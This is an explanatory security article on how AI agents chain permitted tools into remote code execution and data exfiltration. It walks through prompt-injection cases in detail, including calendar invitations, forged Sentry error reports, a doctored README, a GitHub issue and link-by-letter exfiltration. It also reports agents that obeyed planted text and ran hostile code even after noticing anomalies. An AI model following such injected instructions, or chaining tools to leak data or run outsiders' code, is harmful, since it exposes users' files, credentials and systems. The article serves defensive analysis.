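# Tool chaining in AI agents: how a permitted retrieval tool can feed an under-sandboxed execution tool

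## How agents use tools, and why permission for each tool is not enough

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses tools, receives their results and chooses again. The tools let it do things outside the conversation, such as search the web, read mail, query a database or run a command. When the output of one call influences the choice or the arguments of a later one, the calls form a tool chain. A chain can do things that no tool in it can do alone, so it is not enough to vet each tool separately by asking what it can reach and what damage it could do. The two outcomes that matter most are remote code execution, where an outsider causes code of their choice to run on someone else's machine, and exfiltration, where private data ends up in a place an outsider can read.

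Suppose a company gives an agent two tools, a file reader and a web client. The file reader can open any document in the company's shared folder but cannot write, delete or reach the network. The reviewer approves it because whatever it reads stays inside. The web client can fetch pages and submit forms at any web address but cannot open files. The reviewer approves it too, because it has nothing private to send. The reviewer is right about each tool on its own, but an agent that holds both can open an internal document and post it to a server outside the company.

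### The agent loop

Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a structured request, which other software acts on. That software, called the harness, lists the tools, asks for approvals, carries out the calls and passes on the results. Suppose a user asks the agent whether the mileage rate in the company's travel policy matches the tax authority's current one.

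1. The harness sends the model the user's question, along with a description of each tool and the arguments it takes.
2. The model replies with a request to call the file reader on the travel policy. Nothing has happened yet; the reply is text in a format that the harness can parse.
3. The harness opens the file.
4. The harness adds the text of the policy to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
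5. The model requests the web client, with the address of the tax authority's page as the argument. The harness fetches the page, adds it to the conversation, and the loop goes on until the model replies with an answer instead of a request.

The model chose this chain of calls, including the file and the address, during the task. The developer wrote only two tool descriptions and a loop. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as a function M(h, T), where h is the conversation so far and T is the set of tools. The function returns either a tool call or a final answer. Every result the harness adds to h is therefore an input to every later choice. In the simplest design the paper describes, the harness makes whatever call the model requests.

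Reviewers of conventional software rely on being able to read the line of code that passes a file's contents to a network function, but an agent has no such line. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChainCaps* that the sequence of tool calls depends on the wording of the prompt, retrieved content and partial results, so an unsafe flow often becomes apparent only when the workflow runs.

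### Retrieval tools, execution tools and MCP

A retrieval tool, such as a calendar reader that lists tomorrow's meetings, brings content into the agent's context. An execution tool, such as a command runner that starts a project's tests, runs commands or code, or triggers a build or deployment. The web client mostly retrieves, but every request also sends something out, even if only an address. Costa and colleagues note that even a plain web search can have effects that outsiders observe, such as a change in a site's visitor statistics.

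Agents often connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which separate programs called MCP servers provide the tools. One server might supply the file reader and another, from a different vendor, the web client. The harness, which MCP calls the "host", gets a list of tools from each server. When the model requests a call, the harness sends the tool's name and arguments to the server that provides it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers this exchange, describes tools as "model-controlled" and recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call. Chaining is an ordinary use of the protocol, whose designers rely on the model to pass results from one tool to another. In their shopping example, one tool creates a basket and returns an identifier, which the model must supply when it calls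 the tool that adds an item.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) adds a rule that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another. The rule is sensible for privacy, but it means that neither server's operator in the two-tool example can tell that the form contains the document. The file server receives a request to open a document, and the web server receives a request to submit a form. Only the host handles both calls, so the host has to check them together.

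A reviewer checking a tool before publication also cannot know which other tools it will be used with. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools in public Model Context Protocol (MCP) repositories, which makes about 15.7 billion possible pairs. In a March post about annotations (hints such as "read-only" that a server attaches to a tool), the protocol's maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026) wrote that whether a mail-search tool is safe depends on what else the agent has. They also mention a chain in which a malicious calendar event reached a code execution tool.

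### Indirect prompt injection

In the mileage task, the agent did only what its user wanted. With indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in content the agent retrieves, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve the candidate.

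To attack the agent that has the file reader and the web client, an outsider only needs to place instructions on a page the agent is likely to visit. These could be to read a certain internal document and enter its contents into a form. Once the instructions are in the model's context, the model may well request the file reader and then the web client. The harness carries out both calls because both tools are permitted. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar attack on GitHub, where injected instructions led an agent to read files from a private repository and publish them in a public commit or pull request. An outsider can also influence the arguments of a call without changing the agent's plan. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) lists malicious text that passes unchecked from one tool into the arguments of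 another among the typical weaknesses of chained calls.

David C argues that prompt injection is hard to fix because a language model has no separate channel for data. A database engine can treat a value as data whatever it contains, but a language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, including both the user's request and the stranger's page. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) go further and argue that no rule about which information flows are legitimate can solve the problem. An attacker can always construct a context in which a blocked flow looks legitimate, and a defender who tightens the rule starts to block legitimate flows.

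Stronger models are better at resisting injected requests. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports tests on 27 models in which the injected request posed as a necessary step of the user's task. Cheaper models suited to high-volume work attempted the unauthorised call in 60% of trials on average, and flagship models in 19%. One flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro, never attempted it. These figures count attempts in a sealed test, not breaches, and resisting a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a model would resist an attacker who can keep trying. It seems wise to assume that the model will sometimes request an unauthorised call, and to ask what the harness does with it.

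### The confused deputy

Programmers met this problem long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Engineers had given its compiler, the program that translates users' source code, permission to write in a system directory so it could keep a statistics file there. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the billing records were lost.

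Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its user and its own licence for the directory, and could not specify which one it was using for which file. Hardy notes that the code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when they added the licence. The file reader in the two-tool example goes wrong in the same way when someone connects the web client, even though its own code has not changed.

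The compiler had what security researchers call *ambient authority*. When a program with ambient authority names an object, the system grants access based on the program's identity, and the name doesn't show whom the program is acting for. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have directed the compiler to use it.

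An agent that acts with its user's rights is in the compiler's position. It can open whatever the user can open, even if the model took the file name from a stranger's page. According to the MCP specification, an identifier that the model carries from one call to the next "is a name, not a capability", and the server should check the caller's rights each time. In the two-tool example, that check passes because the caller is the user's agent and the user may read the document.

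*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused-deputy attack as access to a resource s where (user, s) ∉ R but (agent, s) ∈ R, with R being the set of permitted pairs. In its example, an employee who may not see the salary database asks an agent that may. A common repair, running the agent with the employee's own rights, prevents this attack. It does not prevent the attack through the posted document, because there the user has full rights to the file and the instruction comes from a third party, who does not appear in the formula.

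The older advice is to grant less authority. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out design principles that engineers still use. The web page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* restates two that apply to agents. Least privilege means that every program and user works with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized.

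Each tool in the example already satisfies least privilege, because a file reader has to read and a web client has to send. Together they give the agent more privilege than it needs, but only the task makes this apparent. Answering the mileage question requires both tools but never requires sending the policy's text outside the company. David C relays a simple rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes a party's text drops to that party's privileges. After reading a public page, the agent would have only a stranger's rights and could no longer open internal files. This would stop the attack, but it would also stop the mileage task whenever the model happened to fetch the web page first.

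Common agent software lacks complete mediation by default. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of two frameworks for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of a payments toolkit from Stripe. All three control which tools an agent has, but developers must add their own check of whether a particular call, with its particular arguments, is allowed. In a demonstration on a mock shop, LangChain's default code redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account because the tool was permitted and the account number was in the right format.

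Checking the arguments would have caught that case, but it catches the posted document only if the destination is off limits. If the company has approved a public forum as a place its agents may write to, both the read and the post pass the check, and the document leaks. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor that checks neither the content nor the quantity of the data being passed cannot prevent leakage to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders. Jiang and colleagues call this pattern permission laundering. A source is the point in a chain where untrusted or private data enters, and a sink is the point where data has a consequential effect. When they ran 56 adversarial tasks on five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 (newer models have since overtaken both), restricted data reached a forbidden sink or was used to authorise one in 25% to 68% of undefended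 runs, depending on the model. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formally proves, using a deliberately minimal case, that two sets of capabilities can each be safe alone but reach a forbidden result together.

### Integrity failures and confidentiality failures

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* distinguished the unauthorised release of information from its unauthorised modification. For agents, the corresponding distinction is between confidentiality, which concerns who may read data, and integrity, which concerns how far anyone should trust it. The two vary independently. Costa and colleagues contrast a search of a corporate database, whose results are confidential and trusted, with a search of the public web, whose results are public and untrusted. A mailbox is both confidential and untrusted, because it is private but contains text written by strangers.

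An integrity failure occurs when outside content reaches a sink that it should not be able to influence. If the example agent also has a command runner, text from a web page may determine which command runs. If the command runner is under-sandboxed, meaning it has more access to its host than its tasks require, whoever wrote that text can delete files or install a program, even if the machine holds no secrets.

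A confidentiality failure occurs when private data reaches someone with no right to it, which can happen without an attacker. Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar agent whose user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent correctly moves the meeting, but it reveals the appointment to colleagues in its email explaining the change.

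The posted document involves both failures, because a stranger's text determined which calls the agent made, and those calls leaked the file. Willison, a software developer who writes about agent security, similarly distinguishes two dangerous combinations. One is untrusted input with tools that act for the user. The other is private data with untrusted instructions and a way to send the data out.

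A control that prevents one of these failures, harmful commands or data leaks, may not prevent the other. A sandbox enforces limits on the files, processes, network addresses and credentials that running code can reach, which restricts the damage a hostile command can do. But *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a leak that happens entirely inside "any reasonable sandbox", in which the agent reads a private file through one permitted call and sends it to a cloud-hosted model through another. A rule that stops private data from leaving would block that leak but would not stop a disk-wiping command from a web page.

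## How retrieved content becomes a running command

Text that an outsider puts on a web page or in a calendar can lead to a running command only if the agent acts on it through an execution tool. This may happen in two ways. The agent may follow an instruction in the text to request a command, or it may treat the retrieved content as a program, save it and run it.

### Obeyed text and executed data

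Retrieved text can become a running command through indirect prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in the text and issues the command. This route works only if the model follows those instructions, so a model that is good at refusing them will block it some of the time.

Retrieved data that gets executed doesn't have to persuade the model of anything. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads one of the results, writes it to a file and runs the file. A developer might well do the same, but if the file contains something besides the patch, that runs too. The chain may contain no text addressed to the model, in which case a filter that looks for injected instructions will find nothing. The useful questions are whether anyone had a reason to trust the file and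 what it could access once it ran.

Attackers often plant a sentence that gets the agent to fetch a program, and the program does the harm. This lets them keep the sentence short and unremarkable, and change the program after the sentence is in place.

### Direct hand-over and carriers

Wu and colleagues distinguish two ways the outsider's material gets from one tool to the next. In a direct hand-over, a field in one tool's output becomes an argument of a later call, perhaps after the model has edited it. For example, a search tool returns a `url`, and the agent calls `download(url)`. In the other pattern, the material passes through a carrier, such as a file. The agent calls `write_file(path, content)` and later `run(path)`. Database records, search indexes and caches can also be carriers.

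A hand-over through a carrier is harder to catch by checking calls one at a time. After a direct hand-over, the outsider's data is in the later call's arguments, so a check on that call can at least see an odd address or command. With a carrier, the argument is only a file name, often one the agent made up, and someone asked to approve `run(fix.sh)` can't tell from the call where `fix.sh` came from. A carrier can also outlast the conversation. One agent may save a file on Monday and a different agent may run it on Thursday, with no trace of Monday's web search in its context.

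Sometimes an agent needs no execution tool because another program runs what it writes. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes coding agents that could write only inside a project folder, but programs outside the sandbox later ran what the agents had written there. In one case, an extension of the code editor Cursor started a Python interpreter that the agent had altered.

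Both code that gets executed and text that an agent obeys can arrive directly or through a carrier, such as a search index. For example, an agent can paste downloaded code straight into a code runner. Text that one agent saved in a search index can also reach another agent weeks later, and that agent may obey it.

### The calendar event that ran code

The best-known and most debated case combines both routes. On 9 February 2026, the browser security company LayerX published *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, which describes how a Google Calendar entry led Anthropic's assistant, Claude, to run a stranger's code on the user's computer.

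Claude Desktop is Anthropic's application for personal computers. Desktop Extensions are MCP servers that run on the same computer, each packaged as a single file that the user can install with a click. The demonstration used a calendar reader and Desktop Commander, an extension that runs commands.

1. An event appeared in the user's calendar. CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) describes it as an invitation, which is something a stranger can send. The text of the event listed two chores: copy a certain code repository to a folder on the user's disk, then run its build file.
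2. The user asked Claude to check the latest events in Google Calendar and "take care of it". The request contained nothing about code or commands.
3. Claude called the calendar reader, and the harness added the events to its context.
4. Claude took the two chores to be the thing that needed taking care of. It looked through its tools for one that could do them and chose Desktop Commander.
5. Desktop Commander fetched the code and ran the build. A build file is a list of commands. They usually compile a program, but they can be any commands at all, so whoever writes the build file decides what the machine does.

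Claude followed the calendar event's text as instructions, and words from the calendar reader's output passed directly into the command runner's arguments. The repository reached the command runner through a folder on the user's disk, and its contents were executed. The commands Claude composed were ordinary ones that developers type every day, and the harmful part could sit entirely in the repository.

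LayerX stresses that it used no hidden text or obfuscation, and argues that a human assistant would have understood the request as one about managing the schedule. That is probably true, but Claude's reading was not absurd, since the user had told it to deal with an entry and the entry contained two tasks. Vague requests and wrong guesses about them are normal. This wrong guess was so serious because of what the tool at the end of the chain could do.

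LayerX contrasts the Claude extensions, which ran without a sandbox, with Chrome extensions, which run inside one and have no direct access to the system. A Claude extension could read any file, run system commands, fetch stored credentials and change operating system settings, which LayerX calls "full system privileges". Geordie AI's *Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability* states more exactly that the servers run with whatever permissions the user's account has. On a personal laptop the difference is small, because the user's account already has access to the user's documents and keys.

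Accounts differ on whether Anthropic had promised a sandbox. Briefly's *Claude add-on turns Google Calendar into malware courier* says the marketing promised one, and quotes an objection that any container around the extensions falls well short of what people expect from a sandbox. Anthropic's launch announcement lists three safeguards for individual users, none of which limits what a running extension can access: the operating system's keychain stores their secrets, extensions update automatically, and users can audit what they have installed.

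### The dispute over who should fix it

LayerX reported the flaw to Anthropic, which declined to fix it. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* quotes the company's reply that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". Anthropic argued that Claude Desktop's connection to local servers is a development tool that works inside the user's own environment, and that users choose the servers and grant the permissions. A spokesperson added that the attack works only on someone who has deliberately installed these tools and allowed them to run without prompts, and advised the same caution as with other third-party software. In a fuller statement to CSO Online, the company said the security boundary is set by "the user's configuration choices" and the existing controls on the user's system.

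The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth* gives a different reason, attributed to LayerX: the behaviour fits a design meant to let Claude combine tools freely, and a fix would make Claude less useful. This may well be part of the explanation, but Anthropic did not mention it in its statements to the press.

From these accounts, the user must already have done at least three things:

- connected a Google calendar to Claude;
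- installed a command runner, since Claude Desktop cannot execute code as it is first installed, as Geordie AI points out;
- allowed the tools to run without asking each time.

The last of these departs from the usual arrangement. Model Context Protocol's guide to connecting local servers to Claude Desktop describes tools that perform actions "with your approval". LayerX's report does not discuss the setting, and its statement that Claude can chain the tools "without user awareness or consent" is hard to reconcile with it.

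LayerX reports that more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions were affected. It does not say how many of those users had both a calendar reader and a command runner, or how many of that group had approvals turned off for those tools. The number of people open to this particular attack is probably much smaller than 10,000.

LayerX also rated the flaw 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the industry's usual severity scale. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Roy Paz, LayerX's principal security researcher, set the score himself, and according to BeyondMachines' *Claude Desktop Extensions vulnerability exposes users to zero-click RCE*, the flaw has no number in CVE, the industry's common catalogue of vulnerabilities. Monachus Solutions' *Claude Desktop Extensions Zero-Click RCE* (2026) lists ratings that produce a 10, including one for requiring no user interaction.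 That rating is doubtful, because the attack starts only when the user asks Claude to do something about the calendar. With user interaction marked as required, the CVSS 3.1 formula gives 9.6, which still counts as critical. A more serious limit is that the score assumes the vulnerable configuration. It measures how bad the attack is for someone who has set up Claude Desktop this way, not how many people have.

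LayerX overstated how many people were at risk and gave too little weight to how much they had agreed to. Anthropic's defence is still weaker than it looks, because users agreed to each tool separately and no one asked whether text in the calendar could be used to choose commands for the command runner. LayerX found no hard-coded safeguard between the calendar and the command runner.

Desktop Commander did what its author meant it to do, and the danger came from anyone able to send an invitation. The comparison with third-party software, where users have to trust a program's author, therefore also misses the problem, and more care in choosing extensions would not have helped. Anthropic had also encouraged users to take less care. Its launch announcement said that they could install extensions from its directory with "no searching GitHub or vetting code", and its current help page still describes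 the tools there as Anthropic-reviewed. Reviewers checking each extension would have had no reason to reject either of these two.

Outside experts disagree in the same way. Roy Ben Alta, head of the AI company Oakie.ai, told CSO Online that chaining actions is the purpose of an agent and that companies should control which extensions they deploy. Rock Lambros, head of the security firm RockCyber, replied in effect that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for its coding agent, Claude Code, and then shipped Desktop Extensions without one. Paz said that when he tested Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, they asked permission before going beyond the user's explicit instruction. If that holds generally, those products ask at the right point, when the next step is no longer part of the request.

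Anthropic's *MCP, plugins, skills, and hooks* now documents a partial defense for centrally managed installations, where an administrator can set each tool to "allow", "ask" or "blocked". Setting the command runner to "ask" would prompt the user before the calendar attack could run its command. But the setting applies to the tool, not the chain, so the user would see the same kind of prompt for a command they wanted as for one that came from an invitation.

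### Agentjacking: a fake error report

The calendar attack requires a particular pair of extensions, but software developers routinely give agents both a command line and access to their monitoring systems. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes "agentjacking", Tenet's name for an attack on this more common setup.

The attacker's entry point is Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. A website that uses Sentry includes a key (a DSN) in the code it sends to every visitor, so that visitors' browsers can report crashes. The key allows only writing, and Sentry documents it as safe to publish. Anyone who reads the site's code can therefore send Sentry a report of an error that never happened.

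The attacker sends Sentry a fake error report and formats part of it to look like Sentry's own advice for fixing the error. Sentry stores it with the genuine reports. Later, a developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues, and the agent fetches them through Sentry's MCP server. The agent finds the false advice and runs the command it contains. The command installs and starts the attacker's package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The package runs with the developer's privileges, so it can reach cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories.

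Sentry's MCP server returns text from the company's own software and text from strangers in the same form, through a connection that the developer set up and trusts. The mailbox in the previous section has the same mixture, but people know that strangers write to a mailbox, while fewer would expect them to write to an error log. Unlike Claude in the calendar case, the agent here had been asked to do technical work, so running a command to fix an error fit the request.

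Tenet found 2,388 organisations with public keys that would accept a false error report, but this count doesn't show how many of them let an agent read their Sentry errors. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a success rate of 85% across the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, though such a rate depends on the setup and the wording of the injected text. The most telling result, which SC Media describes in *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, is that Tenet got real agents to run its harmless test program at over 100 companies, one of them a technology firm in the Fortune 100. Tenet sells security for agents and has an interest in alarming results, but it got this one from working installations rather than a laboratory.

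The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that the agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. To follow that instruction, an agent would have had to recognise the advice in the server's reply as untrusted, and nothing in the reply marked it as such.

Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June 2026. According to The Next Web, Sentry acknowledged it, declined to fix it at the root, which it called "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one specific string. Sentry has a point, because a service that accepts crash reports from every visitor's browser cannot tell a real crash from an invented one. But it could mark the fields that outsiders can fill in, so that a harness could treat them differently. As with Anthropic and the calendar, each company could fairly say that its own part worked as designed.

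### Friendly Fire: a security review that runs the malware

Both of these attacks involve an outside service that the agent consults, but a folder of source code is enough to carry out an attack. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, showed this in 2026 with a test it called Friendly Fire, in which it got Claude Code and Codex to run a hostile program while they were checking such a folder for security problems.

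The researchers used both agents without MCP servers, plugins or special configuration. Claude Code ran with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in "auto mode", where a classifier decides which commands may run without asking the user. Codex ran with GPT-5.5 and a similar feature called "auto-review". In the more cautious modes, a person would have had to approve the command, though AI Now doubts that a tired or inexpert person would have noticed the danger.

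The researchers took a copy of geopy, an open-source library for working with geographical locations, and added a few files, including a hostile program and a script that looked like a routine code checker but started the program. They also edited the library's README, the general notes that developers read first, to include a short recommendation to run the script before contributing. None of geopy's own code used the program or the script. The user asked the agent, in one line, to perform security testing on the folder.

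The agents read the README, found the script, inspected it and the program, decided both were safe and ran them. No one had to approve anything. The altered library was the source, and its files on disk were the carrier, holding the program until the agents called their command line.

This case falls between text that an agent obeys and data that it executes. The README contained only a plausible note on how the project tests its code, which didn't conflict with the user's wishes. Blunter injections do fail. AI Now mentions that the maintainer of another library, jqwik, added an instruction telling AI agents to delete the tests and code that used the library, and Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped. A recommendation to run the project's own security checker is harder to refuse, because a diligent reviewer might run it. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5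 directly whether the source code contained any prompt injections, neither model found any.

In some runs, Claude Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files did not belong to the original geopy, and in some runs Claude Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code. They ran the program anyway. A human reviewer might have stopped at either point, but in these harnesses the observation only added text to the context, and no rule made permission to execute depend on it.

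AI Now developed the attack for Sonnet 4.6 and found that it worked unchanged on the other three models. It repeated the attack "numerous times, with success" but gives no success rate, so the test shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works. Both companies have since released stronger models. The demonstration stops at the first execution. AI Now argues that an attacker could then break out of a sandbox, citing published flaws in Claude Code's sandbox, but it did not attempt this.

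Its drastic recommendation is that no agent that can execute arbitrary code should take in untrusted data at all. That would rule out most of a coding agent's job, because nearly every project includes code by strangers. The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion. An agent can review untrusted code by reading it, and if it needs to run the code, it should do so where the code can't reach anything of value, as developers did with suspicious files well before they had agents.

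### From a GitHub issue to a cloud project

In the three cases so far, a person asked the agent to do something. Many companies also run agents unattended in the automated jobs that build, test and deploy their software. These jobs often hold credentials for other systems, so a command that runs in one of them may affect those systems as well as the machine it runs on.

*A WIF Of Fresh Access* (Lisichkin, 2026) traces such a chain through the public repository of Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent. Lisichkin works for Pillar Security, which sells protection for agents. The agent sorted the repository's incoming issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone with a GitHub account can post. Each new issue started a job on a temporary machine, called a runner, where the agent read the issue and suggested labels for it.

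Google's developers had meant to limit this agent to a file reader and a command runner that could run only `echo`, which only prints text. They listed these permitted tools in the job's settings, but the current version of Gemini CLI read the list from a setting with a different name and ignored the old one. The job also told the agent to approve its own actions. With no list in force, the software fell back on a rule that allowed every tool and any command.

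Google had dealt with a closely related problem months earlier. In May, *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) had described how an attacker could use a public issue to take control of the same repository. The fix made Gemini CLI enforce lists of permitted tools in self-approving mode, but only lists under the new name, and the repository's own jobs still used the old one.

The rest of the chain depends on a credentials file that an earlier step wrote to the runner's disk so the job could log in to Google Cloud. The file was in plain text, on the assumption that no outsider could read it. Google recommends this login method, Workload Identity Federation, because it replaces permanent keys with short-lived ones. An attacker who had the file while the job was still running could log in as the job's service account, an account for software instead of a person. That account had permission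 to impersonate every other service account in the same cloud project, including one with the Editor role, which allows its holder to change most things in the project.

The chain therefore runs from a public issue to the agent, to a command on the runner, to the credentials file, to the job's account, and then to Editor access. The issue is the source, and the hand-over from issue to command is direct. The credentials file is an unusual carrier because the attacker's command reads the login step's output from it, and it holds no text from the attacker.

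Before Lisichkin discovered that the list of permitted tools had no effect, he tried to get the agent to read the credentials file with the permitted file reader and print it to the job's log with the permitted `echo`. The login token in the file was over 3,000 characters long, and the model failed to copy it correctly past about 900. So even if the list had been enforced, the agent could have chained two harmless-looking tools to leak data, though poorly. With unrestricted commands, the model no longer had to copy anything, because a program could send the file.

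Lisichkin ran the full attack on a laboratory copy of the job, not on Google's repository. His only change was to relax the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) so that the agent would reliably attempt the command. This let him test the faulty configuration separately from the model's tendency to resist odd requests, but the test does not show how often the real agent would have complied. He argues that an attacker could practise on a private copy until some wording worked, which seems right, since the job's settings are public and attempts on a copy alert no one. A member of Google's vulnerability programme confirmed that the real service account had the excessive permission.

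Google accepted the report on 11 June 2026 and had introduced the main fixes by 17 June. It tightened the limits on tools, hid the credentials file from the agent, and changed its setup script so that the job's account can no longer impersonate others across the project. The last change would limit what an attacker could do with a stolen credential, however they got it. Google explained that the project was separate and used only for sorting issues, so the damage would have been modest. But the excessive permission came from a setup script that Google offered to anyone who wanted to run Gemini CLI in automated jobs. Other organisations that had used the script and let strangers' text reach the agent could have exposed projects that held much more to the same attack.

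### The boundaries that were missing

None of these four reports describes a criminal attack, and the people who built the demonstrations chose the conditions, so the reports are better evidence of how such chains work than of how often they succeed. The table sets out each chain. The sink is the point where the outsider's code or command first runs.

| Case | Source | Carrier | Sink | Missing boundary |
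|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar event (LayerX) | Calendar event from an outsider | Folder holding the fetched code | Build on the user's computer | No check between calendar text and the command runner; no sandbox |
| Agentjacking (Tenet Security) | False error report sent to Sentry | Downloaded npm package | Developer's command line | No mark separating strangers' text from Sentry's own advice |
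| Friendly Fire (AI Now Institute) | Altered copy of an open-source library | The library's files on disk | Command line of the reviewing agent | No rule against running the code under review |
| GitHub issue (Lisichkin) | Public issue | None before the command; then the credentials file | Command line on the runner, leading to the cloud project | No working limit on tools; login file within reach; account with excessive permissions |

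## How private data leaves through a permitted tool

The attacks in the previous section all ended with an outsider's code running, but stealing data doesn't require that. If an agent can read private data and take an action that an outsider can observe, an instruction planted in a web page or an email may be enough to make the agent reveal the data through that action, even if the user has permitted every tool involved.

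### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave this name to three abilities that are dangerous in combination:

- access to private data, such as a mailbox or internal files;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written;
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data to the attacker.

The theft requires an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. Without private data, the agent has nothing worth stealing, and if it reads only trusted content, it never receives the attacker's instructions. If it can't communicate externally, it may still obey those instructions and open the file, but it can't send the contents to the attacker.

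Removing one ability stops this kind of theft, but not necessarily the harmful commands and accidental leaks described earlier. The Agents Rule of Two, a later generalisation, also covers harmful commands by including any ability to change things outside the agent among those it limits.

Willison argues that the ability to send data out is usually the easiest of the three to remove, because an agent needs private data and outside content for most useful work. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outbound network requests. OpenAI acknowledges that injected instructions can still reach ChatGPT in this mode and distort its answers. But the limits are fixed rules rather than a model's judgement, so an attacker can't persuade the model to lift them. OpenAI's security chief recommends the mode only for people at elevated risk, because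 it reduces functionality. As Willison points out, the existence of Lockdown Mode implies that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly prevent this kind of data theft.

Anthropic puts more emphasis on resisting the injection. In a test it commissioned and published in August 2026, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its models in Claude Code's auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that any such check could catch a project whose setup notes tell the agent to run a malicious package. That is close to what happened in Friendly Fire. The result is impressive, but blocking the routes by which data can leave also protects against injection wording that no one has tested.

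McKerchar acknowledges in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, that most of the well-known thefts are researchers' demonstrations. The article also cites a Google study that found injected instructions in public web pages, including some attempts to extract data. The study found a 32% rise in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026.

### Web and mail tools

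Any tool that fetches a web address can send data, because the address can contain it. Whoever runs the server can read the address in its log, even if the page doesn't exist.

Willison describes an attack of this kind on the note-taking service Notion in September 2025. A PDF contained hidden instructions for Notion's agent to collect client names and revenue from a private file, put them into a web address and pass it to the search tool. The tool accepted addresses as well as search terms, so the agent could use it to send data.

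One defence is to stop the model from composing addresses. Claude's web-fetching tool could open only addresses that the user had typed or that its companion search tool had returned, with an exception for links on pages it had already fetched. The basic rule would have blocked the Notion attack, but the exception left a way to send data out. Ayush Paul, whose work Willison reported in July 2026, built a site with a separate link for each letter and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. Each visit conveyed one letter, or about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26), so a ten-letter name would take ten visits. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Because he had written all the addresses in advance, a filter looking for private data that the model had added to them would have found none. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages.

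Mail tools are a more obvious exit, and a common precaution is to let the agent write only to its own user. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's inbox without approval, but those messages could contain images stored on other websites. The user's mail program requested the images when the user opened the message. Microsoft's file service, OneDrive, can create download links that require no login. An injected instruction could put such a link into the address of an image on the attacker's website. Opening the message would then send the link to the attacker, who could download the file.

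### Images and links that load by themselves

Chat applications can leak data in the same way. When a model's answer includes an image, the application may fetch it from whatever address the model wrote, with no tool call for the harness to check. An ordinary link can leak data only if the user clicks it or the application fetches a preview.

Developers usually respond by listing the sites from which the application may load images. Salesforce had such a list for its Agentforce product, but it still included an expired domain. Researchers at Noma Security registered the domain and received data about sales leads in their server logs. Salesforce corrected the list and added a check on the links its agent generates.

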